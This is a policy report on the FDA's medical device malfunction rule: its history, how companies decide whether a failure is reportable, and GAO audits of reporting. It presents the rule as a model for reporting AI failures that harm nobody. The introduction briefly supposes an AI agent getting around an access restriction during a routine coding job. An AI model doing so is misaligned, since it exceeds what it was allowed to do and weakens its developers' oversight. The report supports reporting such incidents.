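# The FDA's Medical Device Malfunction Rule as a Precedent for Reporting AI Failures That Hurt Nobody

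## Background: medical device reports and failures that hurt nobody

A nebulizer turns liquid medicine into a mist that a patient breathes in. The National Academies' *Identifying and Understanding Adverse Medical Device Events* reprints a report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about a model meant mainly for home use. A rubber flap on its mouthpiece came off easily, and the person who made the report had found a child holding the loose flap. The report mentions no injury. The person also worried that a child could pull off and choke on a piece of the same soft rubber inside the screw cap. The report complained that the manufacturer had replied only that users should read the instructions.

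A regulator would want to hear about a loose flap before a child chokes, because other units of the same model probably have the same flap. A family that finds one loose will push it back in or throw it away, and can't know whether a hundred other families have done the same.

Since December 1984, the FDA has required device manufacturers to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again, even when nobody was injured. This report calls that requirement the "malfunction rule". It is part of the Medical Device Reporting (MDR) regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, which defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, also abbreviated MDR, is a separate law.

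A rule can require a report only after someone or something has been harmed (a harm trigger), or when something fails dangerously, even if nobody was hurt (a harmless-failure trigger). Medical Device Reporting (MDR) has both triggers, since manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries as well as malfunctions.

People who write AI policy are interested in the malfunction rule because most duties to report AI incidents have harm triggers, meaning they apply only when an incident causes harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. AI misbehavior (conduct by a model that breaks its developer's stated intentions or its authorized limits) may cause no such harm the first time. An AI agent could get around an access restriction during a routine coding job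 without causing harm, and under a harm trigger its developer would not have to tell anyone. California goes further for some deceptive behavior by the most powerful models, but its law is new. The malfunction rule has applied across a whole industry for four decades, so there is a long record of how companies and regulators have handled it.

### Devices, risk classes and who must report

The FDA is the federal agency that regulates drugs, medical devices and most of the US food supply. US law defines a medical device as an instrument, machine, implant, laboratory test or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. An article that works mainly through chemical action in or on the body, or that the body has to metabolize, is generally a drug instead. The definition of a device covers tongue depressors, heart valves and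 some software, such as programs that analyze medical scans.

Devices fall into three classes by risk:

- Class I covers the lowest-risk products, such as elastic bandages. Most reach the market without FDA review.
- Class II covers moderate risk, such as infusion pumps. The manufacturer usually has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- Class III covers the highest risk, including many devices that sustain life, such as implanted pacemakers. The manufacturer generally needs FDA approval based on evidence that the device is safe and effective.

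MDR applies to all three classes of medical device. In 2007, Congress tried to reduce the reporting burden for the lower classes with a statute that called for quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. It covered class I devices, and class II devices that are not permanent implants and do not support or sustain life. But in *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the FDA was still telling companies to report each malfunction separately until it issued further notice.

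A company's duties depend on its place in the supply chain, and hospitals have their own duties. The table follows the summary in the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. A "user facility" is a hospital, nursing home, surgical center, or outpatient diagnostic or treatment center, but not a doctor's office. A "serious injury" is one that threatens life, permanently impairs or damages the body, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent impairment or damage.

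| Who | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA |
| Importers | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer |
| User facilities | Must tell the FDA, and the manufacturer if known | Must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Voluntary |
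| Health professionals, patients, consumers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The bottom right of the table matters most for harmless failures. Nurses, technicians and patients are the people most likely to see a device fail without consequences, and neither they nor the hospital has to tell anyone. The manufacturer has to report, but only after it learns of the failure. In 1998, user facilities sent the FDA 860 malfunction reports and manufacturers sent 31,960, according to counts published by the National Academies. That comparison understates what hospitals contribute, because many manufacturer reports start with a hospital's complaint and the FDA tries to count each event once. Still, nearly everything the agency learns about harmless failures comes through the manufacturer.

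### How malfunctions came into the law

Congress first gave the FDA power to require medical device reports in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The main limit was that a reporting requirement could not be unduly burdensome, given its cost and the need for it. But the House committee behind the bill listed product defects, along with adverse reactions and patient injuries, among the things the FDA could reasonably ask for reports on. The FDA later took this history to mean that Congress wanted protection from potentially hazardous devices as well as those with confirmed hazards.

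The agency used the power eight years later. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014), it published the first MDR regulation on September 14, 1984, and manufacturers and importers had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions from December 13 of that year. In 1985, the first full year, manufacturers filed 18,942 reports. Nearly half of them (8,812) concerned malfunctions, while 9,483 concerned injuries and 585 concerned deaths.

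The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 then extended reporting duties to hospitals and other user facilities, and to domestic distributors, though a 1997 law released the distributors. The Medical Device Amendments of 1992 set a single reporting standard and a single definition of serious injury. They also wrote the duty to report malfunctions into the statute, which left the FDA no discretion to drop it. Until then, the duty had rested on a regulation that the agency could have withdrawn.

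The FDA put all this into effect with a final rule in December 1995. It had received more than 300 comments on a 1991 draft, and its replies in *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995) summarize the arguments for and against reporting harmless failures. Some commenters wanted reports only when there had been a death or serious injury. Many said the scope was too broad and would create more work for everyone involved, with unclear benefits. The FDA did not identify these commenters, so we can't simply attribute the objections to industry, though manufacturers had the most reports to file. One commenter wanted the system limited to malfunctions.

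The FDA answered that a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it recurred is already a significant risk, so the agency needs to know about it. It explained this more fully when discussing another category of events that it planned to make reportable. It wrote that some of those events might have harmed nobody, but knowing about them would let it act to prevent them from happening again.

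The FDA responded to concerns about the burden by saying that it was receiving over 100,000 reports a year and expected about 150,000 in the first year of the new rule. In 1997, the first full calendar year under the rule, it received 99,367, including those sent in summary form. Fears of an excessive number of reports therefore seemed exaggerated at the time. They seem less so now that the FDA receives more than two million reports a year, although three decades of new devices also contributed to that figure.

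Neither side offered evidence on how often malfunction reports had led to fixes. The question was moot by 1995 because the comment period had closed in February 1992 and Congress had settled the matter that June.

The FDA did drop a related requirement from its 1991 draft, which would have made manufacturers run statistical trend analyses on their own reports and describe the results every month. The agency reasoned that the benefits did not match the cost to industry and that it could analyze the data itself fairly cheaply by computer. Companies still had to watch for trends that called for urgent action. But the government took on more of the routine search for patterns across reports, which is much of the reason to collect reports of harmless failures.

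### What a harmless failure can reveal

Tests before a device goes on sale can't cover everything that happens to it afterwards. More patients, and different kinds of patients, then use it for longer, in less well-equipped places and with less skilled help. According to the National Academies, reports of failures that caused no harm can expose hazards introduced at these later stages by errors in manufacturing, distribution, storage, maintenance, modification or cleaning for reuse. In the simplest case, a bad production batch, every unit has the defect, and the first to fail may well do so when no patient is depending on it.

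Reports can also improve a design. Manufacturers made pacemakers much less sensitive to interference from microwave ovens and mobile phones after receiving reports of problems, though the National Academies do not separate reports of harmless failures from the others.

All this depends on somebody noticing the failure, which is not always possible. In another report in the same collection, a newborn boy died of bleeding beneath the scalp after a delivery with a vacuum extractor, a suction device that helps pull a baby out. Tests afterwards found that the gauge showed a safe level while the device was producing too much vacuum. The report's writer suspected that this had caused the bleeding, and added that no user could have known the gauge was wrong. If the same gauge had misread during earlier deliveries that ended well, those would have been harmless failures of the kind the FDA wants reported,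 but nobody would have known to report them.

The National Academies wrote that close calls can give valuable signals if analysts at the manufacturer and the FDA "are prepared to notice them." In the mid-2000s, the FDA's analysts first reviewed what they called "Code Blue" events, which included children's deaths, multiple deaths, fires, explosions and severe allergic reactions. That order was sensible, but it meant that a report of a loose flap and an unhurt child had low priority.

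### MAUDE, the public database

The FDA removes personal details and trade secrets from the reports before publishing them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Anyone can search the last ten years of reports by product, manufacturer, date or type of event, and download older ones as files. The agency adds new reports every month. The public has had access since 1999, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, and the main file held about 23.6 million records at the end of 2025. Malfunctions make up most of the reports received each year, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024).

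openFDA, the agency's service for bulk data, gives an idea of the contents. From late April to late August 2026 the most common problem was an implant that failed to fuse with bone (172,790 mentions), followed by incorrect or imprecise readings (156,996). Wireless communication problems came up 52,109 times and pumps that stopped 28,872 times. These counts mix reports of injuries with reports of harmless failures.

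MAUDE can't show how often a device fails, because it doesn't record how many are in use or how often people use them. It is also incomplete. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found about 12,000 adverse events missing from MAUDE's totals.

In 2026 the FDA set out to replace MAUDE. On March 11 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), an expanded and renamed version of its database for drug reports. AEMS is meant to take in reports on every kind of product the FDA regulates. RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* gave the end of May as the target for moving device reports to AEMS. MAUDE was still in use after that date. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), dated August 18, was based on the database's monthly update.

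Madris Kinard, who runs the data firm Device Events, told MedTech Dive that the new system should keep the field where reporters describe what happened in their own words. Removing it would most affect reports of harmless failures. Because there was no injury to record, a coded entry for the nebulizer might have shown little more than a detached part, and the child holding it appears only in the written description.

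## How the FDA malfunction rule works

Under the malfunction rule, a manufacturer has to decide whether its device malfunctioned and, if so, whether the malfunction would be likely to lead to death or serious injury if it happened again in that device or a similar one the company sells. The current wording is in *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations.

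That wording is short, so companies also use the explanation the FDA published with its 1995 rule and the agency's 2016 guidance to help them apply it. Only the regulation and the statute behind it are binding, so a company can depart from the guidance if its own approach satisfies both.

An infusion pump, which pushes fluids or drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate, can illustrate each step. Suppose one stops without sounding its alarm while delivering a drug that keeps up the blood pressure of a patient in intensive care. A nurse notices within a minute and moves the drug to another pump, and the patient is unharmed. The next day the nurse mentions the failure to the manufacturer's service technician, who is on the ward to fix something else.

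### A complaint arrives

The hospital has no duty to report the stoppage, because nobody died or suffered a serious injury. The manufacturer's duty begins when its technician learns of the stoppage. Under the FDA's regulation, Part 803, a manufacturer "becomes aware" of most reportable events as soon as any employee has information that reasonably suggests one has occurred. This includes a technician who repairs pumps and has never read the regulation.

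Some commenters on the 1991 draft objected to starting the reporting clock when "any employee" learned of a problem. The FDA replied that companies could train their staff to pass on such news immediately. It also counted contract service workers hired by the manufacturer as employees. Without a rule like this, sales staff could know about a problem for months while the company truthfully denied that its safety department knew.

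News of a malfunction can come in almost any form. The 2016 guidance lists phone calls, emails, sales representatives' reports, scientific articles, legal documents and the company's own internal analyses. It relied on a definition of "complaint" that covered any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a problem with, among other things, a device's quality, reliability, safety or performance. In February 2026 the FDA replaced the quality rules containing that definition with new ones based on ISO 13485, an international standard whose requirements it considers substantially similar to the old ones.

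The company has to evaluate every such complaint to see whether it describes a reportable event. Facts, observations or even professional opinions can be enough to suggest that one has happened, so the company doesn't need proof. But the FDA no longer requires a company to report an event solely because a health professional said it was reportable, according to the agency's *Attachment C*, a summary of the rules for inspectors who visit manufacturers.

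The manufacturer must also investigate the cause. The FDA's 2016 guidance calls for a "good faith effort", which includes at least one written request for information. Phoning a hospital when the company knows nobody can answer does not count. For a malfunction, the company should find out whether a patient was involved and what happened to them. If the hospital keeps the pump, the company can't force it to hand the pump over, but that alone doesn't justify closing the file. The company can still look at similar complaints, that pump's history and how it was made.

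### Did the device malfunction?

A device's performance specifications include every claim in its labeling. If a pump is labeled as providing steady delivery and an alarm whenever delivery stops, and it stops without sounding the alarm, it has failed to meet two specifications.

Because labeling claims count, a company can't narrow the definition of a malfunction by setting low engineering specifications while promising customers more. The regulation ties intended performance to the use for which the company labels or markets the device. Under another section of the eCFR, both labeling claims and advertising can be evidence of that intent.

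Labeling can also exempt a company from reporting a malfunction. Suppose the labeling warns that another manufacturer's tubing will make the pump inoperable, and a hospital uses that tubing anyway. The FDA would not require a malfunction report, because the labeling made clear that the products were incompatible. The company would still have to report any resulting death or serious injury.

A malfunction can still be reportable if it is easy to repair. The technician might reseat a loose connector in five minutes during routine maintenance, but the pump still stopped when it should have been running. The FDA requires a report if the same fault would be likely to cause serious harm the next time.

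### What would happen if it failed again?

The FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again. The company can't argue otherwise, even if it has sold 50,000 of these pumps and heard of this fault only once. It considers only what a repeat would do, without estimating how likely one is.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. The risk from a fault has two parts:

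chance of serious harm = chance that the fault recurs × chance of serious harm if it recurs

Suppose the fault strikes one pump in 50,000 each year, and a stoppage would seriously harm one patient in ten. The risk of serious harm is then one in 500,000 per pump per year, which a company could easily call negligible. The presumption effectively sets the probability of the fault to 1, so the company has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of serious harm is enough to report.

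This presumption is practical because the first report of a fault is weak evidence of how common the fault is. Other users may have ignored it or never noticed it. An estimate made at that point would mostly reflect the company's hopes, and the FDA would have little information to challenge it. The agency's inspection instructions put the presumption more mildly, saying that what happened once can happen again, but they direct companies to the same question about the potential outcome. Under this approach, an AI company could not justify withholding a report by calling a model's misbehavior a one-off.

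The nurse's quick reaction doesn't excuse the company from reporting either. The 2016 guidance covers almost the same case, in which a health worker sees a device malfunctioning and steps in before it can hurt the patient. The company should report the event if the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury on another occasion. The inspection instructions describe reportable malfunctions as "potential" deaths or serious injuries that some circumstance prevented, which in this case was that a nurse was looking at the right screen.

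In 1995 the FDA listed five circumstances in which a malfunction is reportable. Any one of them is enough:

1. The chance that a recurrence would cause a death or serious injury is "not remote".
2. The malfunction affects the device catastrophically, in a way that may lead to a death or serious injury.
3. The device fails to perform its essential function, which compromises its value for treatment, monitoring or diagnosis and could cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.
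4. The malfunction involves a long-term implant, or a device that supports or sustains life.
5. The manufacturer takes, or would have to take, certain corrective steps under the device law because of the malfunction, such as a recall.

The stopped pump meets at least two of these. It failed to perform its essential function, which is to deliver the drug. A sudden loss of the drug could also let the patient's blood pressure fall to a life-threatening level, and few doctors would call that chance remote.

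The FDA reads "essential function" broadly, to include any use that doctors widely prescribe as well as the uses on the label. A pump maker therefore can't disregard a dangerous failure just because it never sold the pump for that treatment. Indirect harm also counts. If a faulty blood sugar meter shows the wrong number, a patient who trusts it may take a dangerous dose of insulin.

The FDA says in its 2016 guidance that a company has to report a long-term implant's malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This is narrower than the literal wording of the fourth item, which covers every implant malfunction, however trivial. A pacemaker's failure to stimulate the heart would clearly have to be reported, while a wrong time on its stored records probably would not. The FDA mentions only implants here, but it goes on to exempt any malfunction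 that isn't likely to cause serious harm, so the same reasoning presumably covers life-supporting devices too.

### Similar devices

The company must also consider what the fault would do in similar devices that it sells. The FDA generally treats two devices as similar if they share three things:

- the basic design and performance characteristics that affect safety and effectiveness
- the intended use and function
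- the regulatory classification and product code (the FDA's code for a type of device)

A different color or a new carrying handle doesn't make a pump a different device for this purpose.

The rule can cover failures in other countries. Suppose the stopped pump was a model that a foreign manufacturer sells only outside the United States, and that it sells a similar model to US hospitals. If the same malfunction in the US model would be likely to cause serious harm, then under the guidance the company should report the foreign failure, even though the FDA has never cleared the foreign model. A flaw in a shared design may well appear first in the market with more units in use.

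### Deadlines

The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, counted from the day after it becomes aware. If the technician hears about the pump on June 1, the report is due by July 1. Even if the company doesn't know the cause by then, it has to send what it knows or could reasonably find out and explain what is missing. Any required information it receives later is due within 30 days of receipt.

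If the company later learns that the patient suffered a serious injury, it must reclassify the event. The reporting form allows only one type per event, so a company that knows a malfunction caused a serious injury marks only "serious injury." The malfunction reports in MAUDE should therefore be those in which the company knew of no death or serious injury, although some may involve minor harm.

A manufacturer has only five work days to report an event that requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Remedial action means something beyond routine maintenance that is necessary to prevent a recurrence, and the FDA doesn't count a repair to the single device that failed. If the manufacturer's engineers traced the stoppage to a bad batch of connectors, and managers saw that they had to recall hundreds of pumps, the five-day deadline would apply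 to the report of the event that led them to act. Reports of further stoppages covered by the same recall would again have a 30-day deadline.

The five-day reporting period begins only when someone who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job includes collecting and reporting adverse events, recognizes that a threat to public health requires action. The FDA doesn't expect a receptionist, or even a technician, to recognize such a threat. The responsible person might learn of the danger from a statistical trend or from one event that exposes a serious design flaw. The agency can also make a written request for five-day reports of a particular problem, in which case the period begins when any employee learns of an occurrence.

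The 1991 draft had set this deadline at three days. The FDA lengthened it after commenters said they needed more time, and told companies not to delay or interrupt a fix in order to write the report.

Not every malfunction leads to its own report on this schedule. The FDA can grant exemptions, and it lets makers of many types of device report malfunctions in quarterly summaries.

Under the regulation, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that it is one. Without this provision, a company might hesitate to put a harmless stoppage on a public record, where a future patient's lawyer could find it.

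### Deciding not to report

A company need not report a malfunction if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to reasonably conclude that a recurrence would not be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The regulation's examples of qualified people are physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers. The company can rely on its own employees or, if none are qualified, hire a consultant.

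Deciding to report an event is easier than deciding not to. The inspection instructions allow a clerk with no medical background to review events and make decisions based on facts, but that clerk can't decide against reporting when the decision depends on medical judgment. Inspectors are to check the credentials of whoever made that decision.

People may also disagree about the facts. One doctor might think the pump malfunctioned while another thinks the tubing was kinked. The manufacturer has to investigate and weigh the conflicting opinions, but it doesn't have to report the event if it concludes that there was no malfunction or that serious harm would be unlikely.

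Either way, the company must keep a file documenting how it reached the decision. The FDA recommends including the name and title of the person who made the decision. The company must keep the file for two years after the event or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, even if it stops selling the device. FDA employees can inspect and copy these files at any reasonable time.

The FDA can check a company's decision not to report a malfunction, but it usually has to visit the company to do so. An unreported malfunction doesn't appear in MAUDE, where a hospital or an outside researcher might notice it. Analysts can't compare it with similar failures at other companies either.

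Failing to submit a required report is illegal under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The government can respond with seizures, court injunctions, civil fines or criminal prosecution. A company can face these actions for not reporting a pump malfunction even if the pump never injured anyone.

### A cosmetic fault and a nurse's mistake

A pump that runs perfectly can still malfunction in the regulatory sense if it fails to meet a specification. For example, its casing might turn yellow after six months when the specifications call for a finish that lasts ten years. Even if the FDA's presumption applies and every casing turns yellow, nobody gets hurt, so the company records and evaluates the complaint but doesn't report it to the FDA. The company could have to report the malfunction if the discoloration spread to the display and made a dose hard to read.

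Suppose instead that the nurse types 100 milliliters an hour when the prescription is for 10, and the pump delivers fluid at that rate. The nurse corrects the mistake a minute later, and the patient is fine. The company doesn't have to report this, even though the same mistake could kill someone next time. Under the 2016 guidance, an event needs no report if it resulted solely from user error, the device had no other performance issue, and nobody died or was seriously injured. The company should still keep the information in its complaint files.

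The company would have had to report the same mistake if the patient had died. One commenter complained that this requirement would blame devices for their users' errors. The FDA answered in 1995 that such reports may reveal inadequate instructions or warnings, and that better labeling could then prevent injuries. It added in the 2016 guidance that user errors often reflect problems with labeling, the user interface or other parts of the design.

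That reasoning applies equally to mistakes that hurt nobody. If nurses on twenty wards keep entering an extra zero on the same keypad and catching it in time, the keypad probably needs a new design. But the manufacturer may be able to treat each case as pure user error and report none of them, so MDR requires reports of this kind of failure only when someone is harmed.

How much this exclusion leaves out depends on the word "solely". A key that registers one press as two is a performance issue, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. A decimal point that is hard to see from the bedside is a less certain case, because the FDA does not specify what counts as a performance issue. A company could attribute the resulting error to the nurse or to the display.

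The FDA makes a similar distinction for delays in surgery. If a surgical team sets up the wrong size of a correctly labeled device and the patient remains stable during the wait, the manufacturer doesn't have to report the event. But if a broken suture causes the delay, the event may be reportable as a malfunction even if the patient remains stable.

### After somebody has been hurt

Once a malfunction has caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes that the same malfunction is likely to do so again. The company must then report each further case it learns of, including those that hurt nobody.

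This second presumption matters most for faults that first looked minor. For example, the clamp holding a pump to its pole might sometimes slip, letting the pump slide down a few inches. The manufacturer's biomedical engineer reviews the first dozen complaints and reasonably concludes that serious harm is unlikely. Then a pump slides further than usual and pulls a line out of a patient, who loses a dangerous amount of blood. The company must report that injury and every clamp slip after it, even those as minor as the first dozen.

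Under the presumption of recurrence, the FDA assumes only that a fault will happen again, and the company judges how dangerous that would be. After an injury, the FDA also presumes that a recurrence would be dangerous.

The presumption ends if the malfunction causes or contributes to no further deaths or serious injuries for two years, or if the company can show with valid data that the chance of another is remote. A company that stops reporting after two years should send the FDA a signed notice summarizing its data and reasoning, and the agency may ask questions within 30 days of receiving it. A company that wants to stop sooner can request an exemption, supported by details such as how often the malfunction occurs, but should keep reporting until the FDA agrees.

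Two years without an injury can be weak evidence. Suppose the clamp slips 50 times a year and one slip in 200 causes a serious injury. Even if the company fixed nothing, it would have about a 61 percent chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of going two years without a serious injury. The FDA recommends that companies develop valid data specific to the device and the malfunction, which could include tests of a redesigned clamp, but its guidance presents this data as an alternative to the two injury-free years.

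### How likely is "likely"?

The regulation defines terms as ordinary as "hospital" and "work day", but not "likely". Neither the FDA's 1995 explanation nor its 2016 guidance gives a number for it. A similar question arose over the 1991 draft, which required reports when there was a "probability" that a device had caused harm. A few commenters wanted that to mean more than 50 percent. Congress removed the word from the reporting standard in 1992, so the FDA dropped its definition of the word without having to choose a figure.

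This leaves a wide gap between the regulation and the 1995 list. In ordinary English, an event with a 5 percent chance is unlikely, but the chance isn't remote. If one stoppage in 20 would seriously injure the patient, a company that took "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would not report, while a company that followed the FDA's list probably would. The list gives a good idea of what the agency expects, but the statute and the regulation use the word "likely."

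The company also has to imagine how the next failure would happen. The FDA tells companies to consider the potential outcome, but not how bad a case to assume. Many patients on infusion pumps are receiving ordinary fluids and could safely go without them for half an hour, but others depend on a drug from minute to minute. A manufacturer that averages over all its patients will judge a pump failure much less dangerous than one that pictures a patient in intensive care.

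The same problem arises with people who might prevent the harm. Under the guidance, an event can still be reportable even though a nurse intervened, but the guidance doesn't settle how far a company may rely on nurses to intervene if the malfunction recurs. If the pump had sounded its alarm when it stopped, the manufacturer could have argued that someone nearly always responds within a minute or two. That may be true in a well-staffed intensive care unit but quite wrong in a patient's home at night.

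The FDA leaves room for manufacturers' judgment even where a numerical threshold might seem natural. For example, it has set no dose above which a manufacturer must report that a radiation therapy machine delivered the wrong treatment without demonstrable injury. The manufacturer must judge whether the error would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again.

The presumption of recurrence stops a manufacturer from dismissing a failure as unlikely to happen again, but the manufacturer is still the first to judge how dangerous the failure is. Two companies could receive the same complaint about a stopped pump, and one might report it to the FDA while the other might only file a note in which its biomedical engineer concludes that no report is needed. An inspector who read the signed note two years later would have to decide whether that conclusion was reasonable.

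## Early audits of hospitals and manufacturers

A complaint reaches a manufacturer's file only if somebody notices the failure and tells the company. If the company then reports it, the FDA still has to act on the report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, audits federal agencies for Congress. It examined this process repeatedly between 1986 and 1997 and found that information was lost at every step.

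### The 1986 hospital survey

The GAO studied what happened to information about device problems that hospital staff encountered. The official who directed the study described its method to a House subcommittee in *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987). The auditors sent screening questionnaires to a nationally representative sample of 2,038 community hospitals with at least 50 beds, and 81 percent returned at least one. Each respondent described a significant problem from 1984 with one of ten types of device. If the hospital had told an outside organization, the auditors contacted that organization, then whomever it had told, until they found the report at the FDA or found where it had stopped.

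The ten types were:

- replacement heart valves
- lens implants for the eye
- dialysis systems
- breathing tubes and their cuffs
- infusion pumps
- anesthesia machines
- infant warmers
- electrosurgical tools, which cut and seal tissue with an electric current
- pneumatic tourniquets
- heart rhythm alarms

A panel of experts chose these devices because it expected them to cause problems, which gave the auditors plenty of reports to follow. The survey therefore can't show how often devices in general fail. Its total of 1,175 problems, give or take 115, is a projection of what the GAO would have found by asking every such hospital for one significant problem.

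About 9 percent of the problems in the survey had injured a patient, most often with a burn. Hospital staff thought 37 percent had the potential to cause death or serious injury. A rule that required reports only when someone was harmed would have covered at most the 9 percent, so the survey gives some idea of how much a rule that also covered harmless failures could add.

Very few of these problems reached the FDA. Hospitals reported 593 of them, or 51 percent, to an outside organization. Nearly all of those reports went to manufacturers, distributors or service centers, and 83 percent of them were oral. More than half of the reports meant for manufacturers went only to regional offices, which may not have forwarded them. Others went to independent distributors, which had no duty to pass anything on. The auditors found only 12 percent of the incidents in the manufacturers' central files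 and fewer than 1 percent in the FDA's. The GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), the original report, puts the share that never reached the FDA at 99 percent.

The GAO found that hospitals took steps to prevent a recurrence in 85 percent of cases, and that about half of the problems they reported to manufacturers and distributors led to a repair or replacement. Hospitals were almost twice as likely to report a problem if a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device. This suggests that many called the manufacturer to get a machine fixed, which didn't help other hospitals with the same model. More than half of the staff surveyed didn't know that the FDA had a system for reporting problems.

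Hospitals were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured someone. They reported fewer than half of those cases and did not report the one death in the survey. Chelimsky did not explain why, but FDA officials later said that fear of liability deterred hospital staff from reporting. If that was the reason here too, people may be more willing to report a failure before it hurts anyone, which would support requiring reports of harmless failures. I wouldn't put much weight on this, though, because the survey included few injuries.

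The survey covered 1984, and the malfunction rule took effect only that December, so these figures describe conditions before the rule. The GAO expected the rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers can't report problems that hospitals don't tell them about.

### Manufacturers under the new rule

The rule did bring in more reports. According to the GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), the FDA received about 2,500 voluntary reports annually before the rule and about 18,000 reports annually in the first three years after it.

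Only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Bowsher, the head of the GAO, testified in *Medical Devices* (1989) that the FDA couldn't tell which of the others were breaking the rule and which had nothing to report. When the agency first inspected a group of manufacturers for compliance, a third did not know that the rule existed, but 37 percent had received no problem reports about their devices. The FDA had not chosen the group at random, so neither figure could be applied to the whole industry.

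The GAO proposed two ways to settle the matter. One was to inspect a proper statistical sample of companies, but the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, refused. The other was to have every company state each year how many reports it had filed, or that it had nothing to report. The FDA objected that this would burden companies without any benefit, but Congress wrote the requirement into the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The FDA was still not enforcing the requirement in early 1997 because it was revising the wording after companies raised concerns about liability.

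Between 1983 and 1989, the manufacturer of a home apnea monitor, which sounds an alarm when a baby stops breathing, received at least 70 complaints that associated the monitor with deaths. The company kept records of the complaints but did not fully comply with the reporting rule, according to the GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor*. The FDA carried out eight formal inspections between 1984 and 1989 but did not identify the underreporting until four years after the rule began. Even a rule that required reports only when someone was harmed would have covered these deaths. Decades later, Philips also withheld complaints about its breathing machines.

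The FDA also struggled to analyze the reports it did receive. By 1989 it had a backlog of more than 10,000 malfunction reports. Its analysts had no procedural guidelines, and they closed about 62 percent of all reports as "baseline data" to be kept for comparison with later ones. Keeping reports of harmless failures for this purpose is reasonable only if somebody later makes the comparison, and the GAO found that the system had a limited capacity to identify trends.

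The GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* found that almost half of the most serious recalls it studied had no associated device report, which means the reporting system gave no early warning in those cases. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, because some of the companies may have found the defect in their own tests before any device failed in use.

### Four times as many reports

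By the time the GAO returned to the subject in the 1990s, the FDA no longer lacked reports from manufacturers. Manufacturers filed about 75,200 reports in fiscal years 1987 to 1990 and about 282,700 in the next four years. The GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) nevertheless concluded that the system was not providing early warning about problem devices.

Much of the increase came from silicone breast implants, which accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports in fiscal years 1992 to 1994. The FDA couldn't afford to have all the reports entered into its database, so it entered reports of deaths and serious injuries first. A backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports built up between March 1994 and April 1995, and many did not get into the database until 1996.

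The FDA said it had screened these reports for hazards needing immediate attention and the delay had not compromised public health. Screening might catch a report that is alarming by itself, but an analyst can't search for patterns among reports that nobody has entered.

The auditors also followed up on 30 reports that had begun with a hospital or other user facility. In 29 of them, they found neither a final cause nor any corrective action. The FDA had once recorded a conclusion for every case but stopped because it took too much staff time.

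The FDA linked 1,099 of its 4,365 classified recalls from 1985 to 1995, or 25 percent, to event reports. This is the best evidence in these audits that reporting led to fixes, but the figure combines reports of malfunctions with reports of deaths and injuries, and a linked report may not have prompted the recall.

The three cases that the FDA described in detail all involved deaths. In one, it had received 102 reports of patients trapped in hospital bed rails between January 1990 and June 1995, and it issued a safety alert that August. The reports covered 68 deaths, 22 injuries and only 12 patients who were unhurt. Most entrapments are probably not fatal, so nurses likely freed many other patients without reporting it.

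Industry representatives proposed that manufacturers stop reporting malfunctions, which made up about a third of their reports. They argued that the reports were costly, that the FDA was too overburdened to evaluate them, and that its inspectors could see companies' own evaluations anyway. An FDA official replied, much as the agency had in 1995, that the choice was between a proactive system and a reactive one. The backlog supported industry's point about the FDA's capacity, but the apnea monitor case had shown that inspections were a poor substitute for malfunction reports.

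The GAO recommended that the FDA analyze trends across reports and share the results with hospitals and manufacturers. According to the GAO's follow-up record, the FDA declined because it lacked staff and because manufacturers already had to analyze trends themselves. Yet in 1995 the FDA had dropped its plan to have manufacturers analyze trends monthly, partly because the agency could do the work cheaply by computer. The FDA and manufacturers could now each regard trend analysis as the other's job.

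### MedSun

The 1990 law required user facilities to report deaths and serious injuries, but few did. The Congressional Budget Office had expected about 40,000 additional reports a year, but the FDA received only about 3,200 a year from these facilities in fiscal years 1992 to 1995, and the law did not require most of them.

In 2002 the FDA tried a different approach with the Medical Product Safety Network, or MedSun. It recruited hospitals, gave them a secure online form, and discussed their reports with them. A contractor taught staff how to report and kept in touch afterwards, according to 24x7's *The FDA tests a more comprehensive program for reporting medical-device errors*. Members must still report what the law requires. Reporting close calls and other risks of harm is voluntary, but the FDA strongly encourages it, according to its *MedSun* page.

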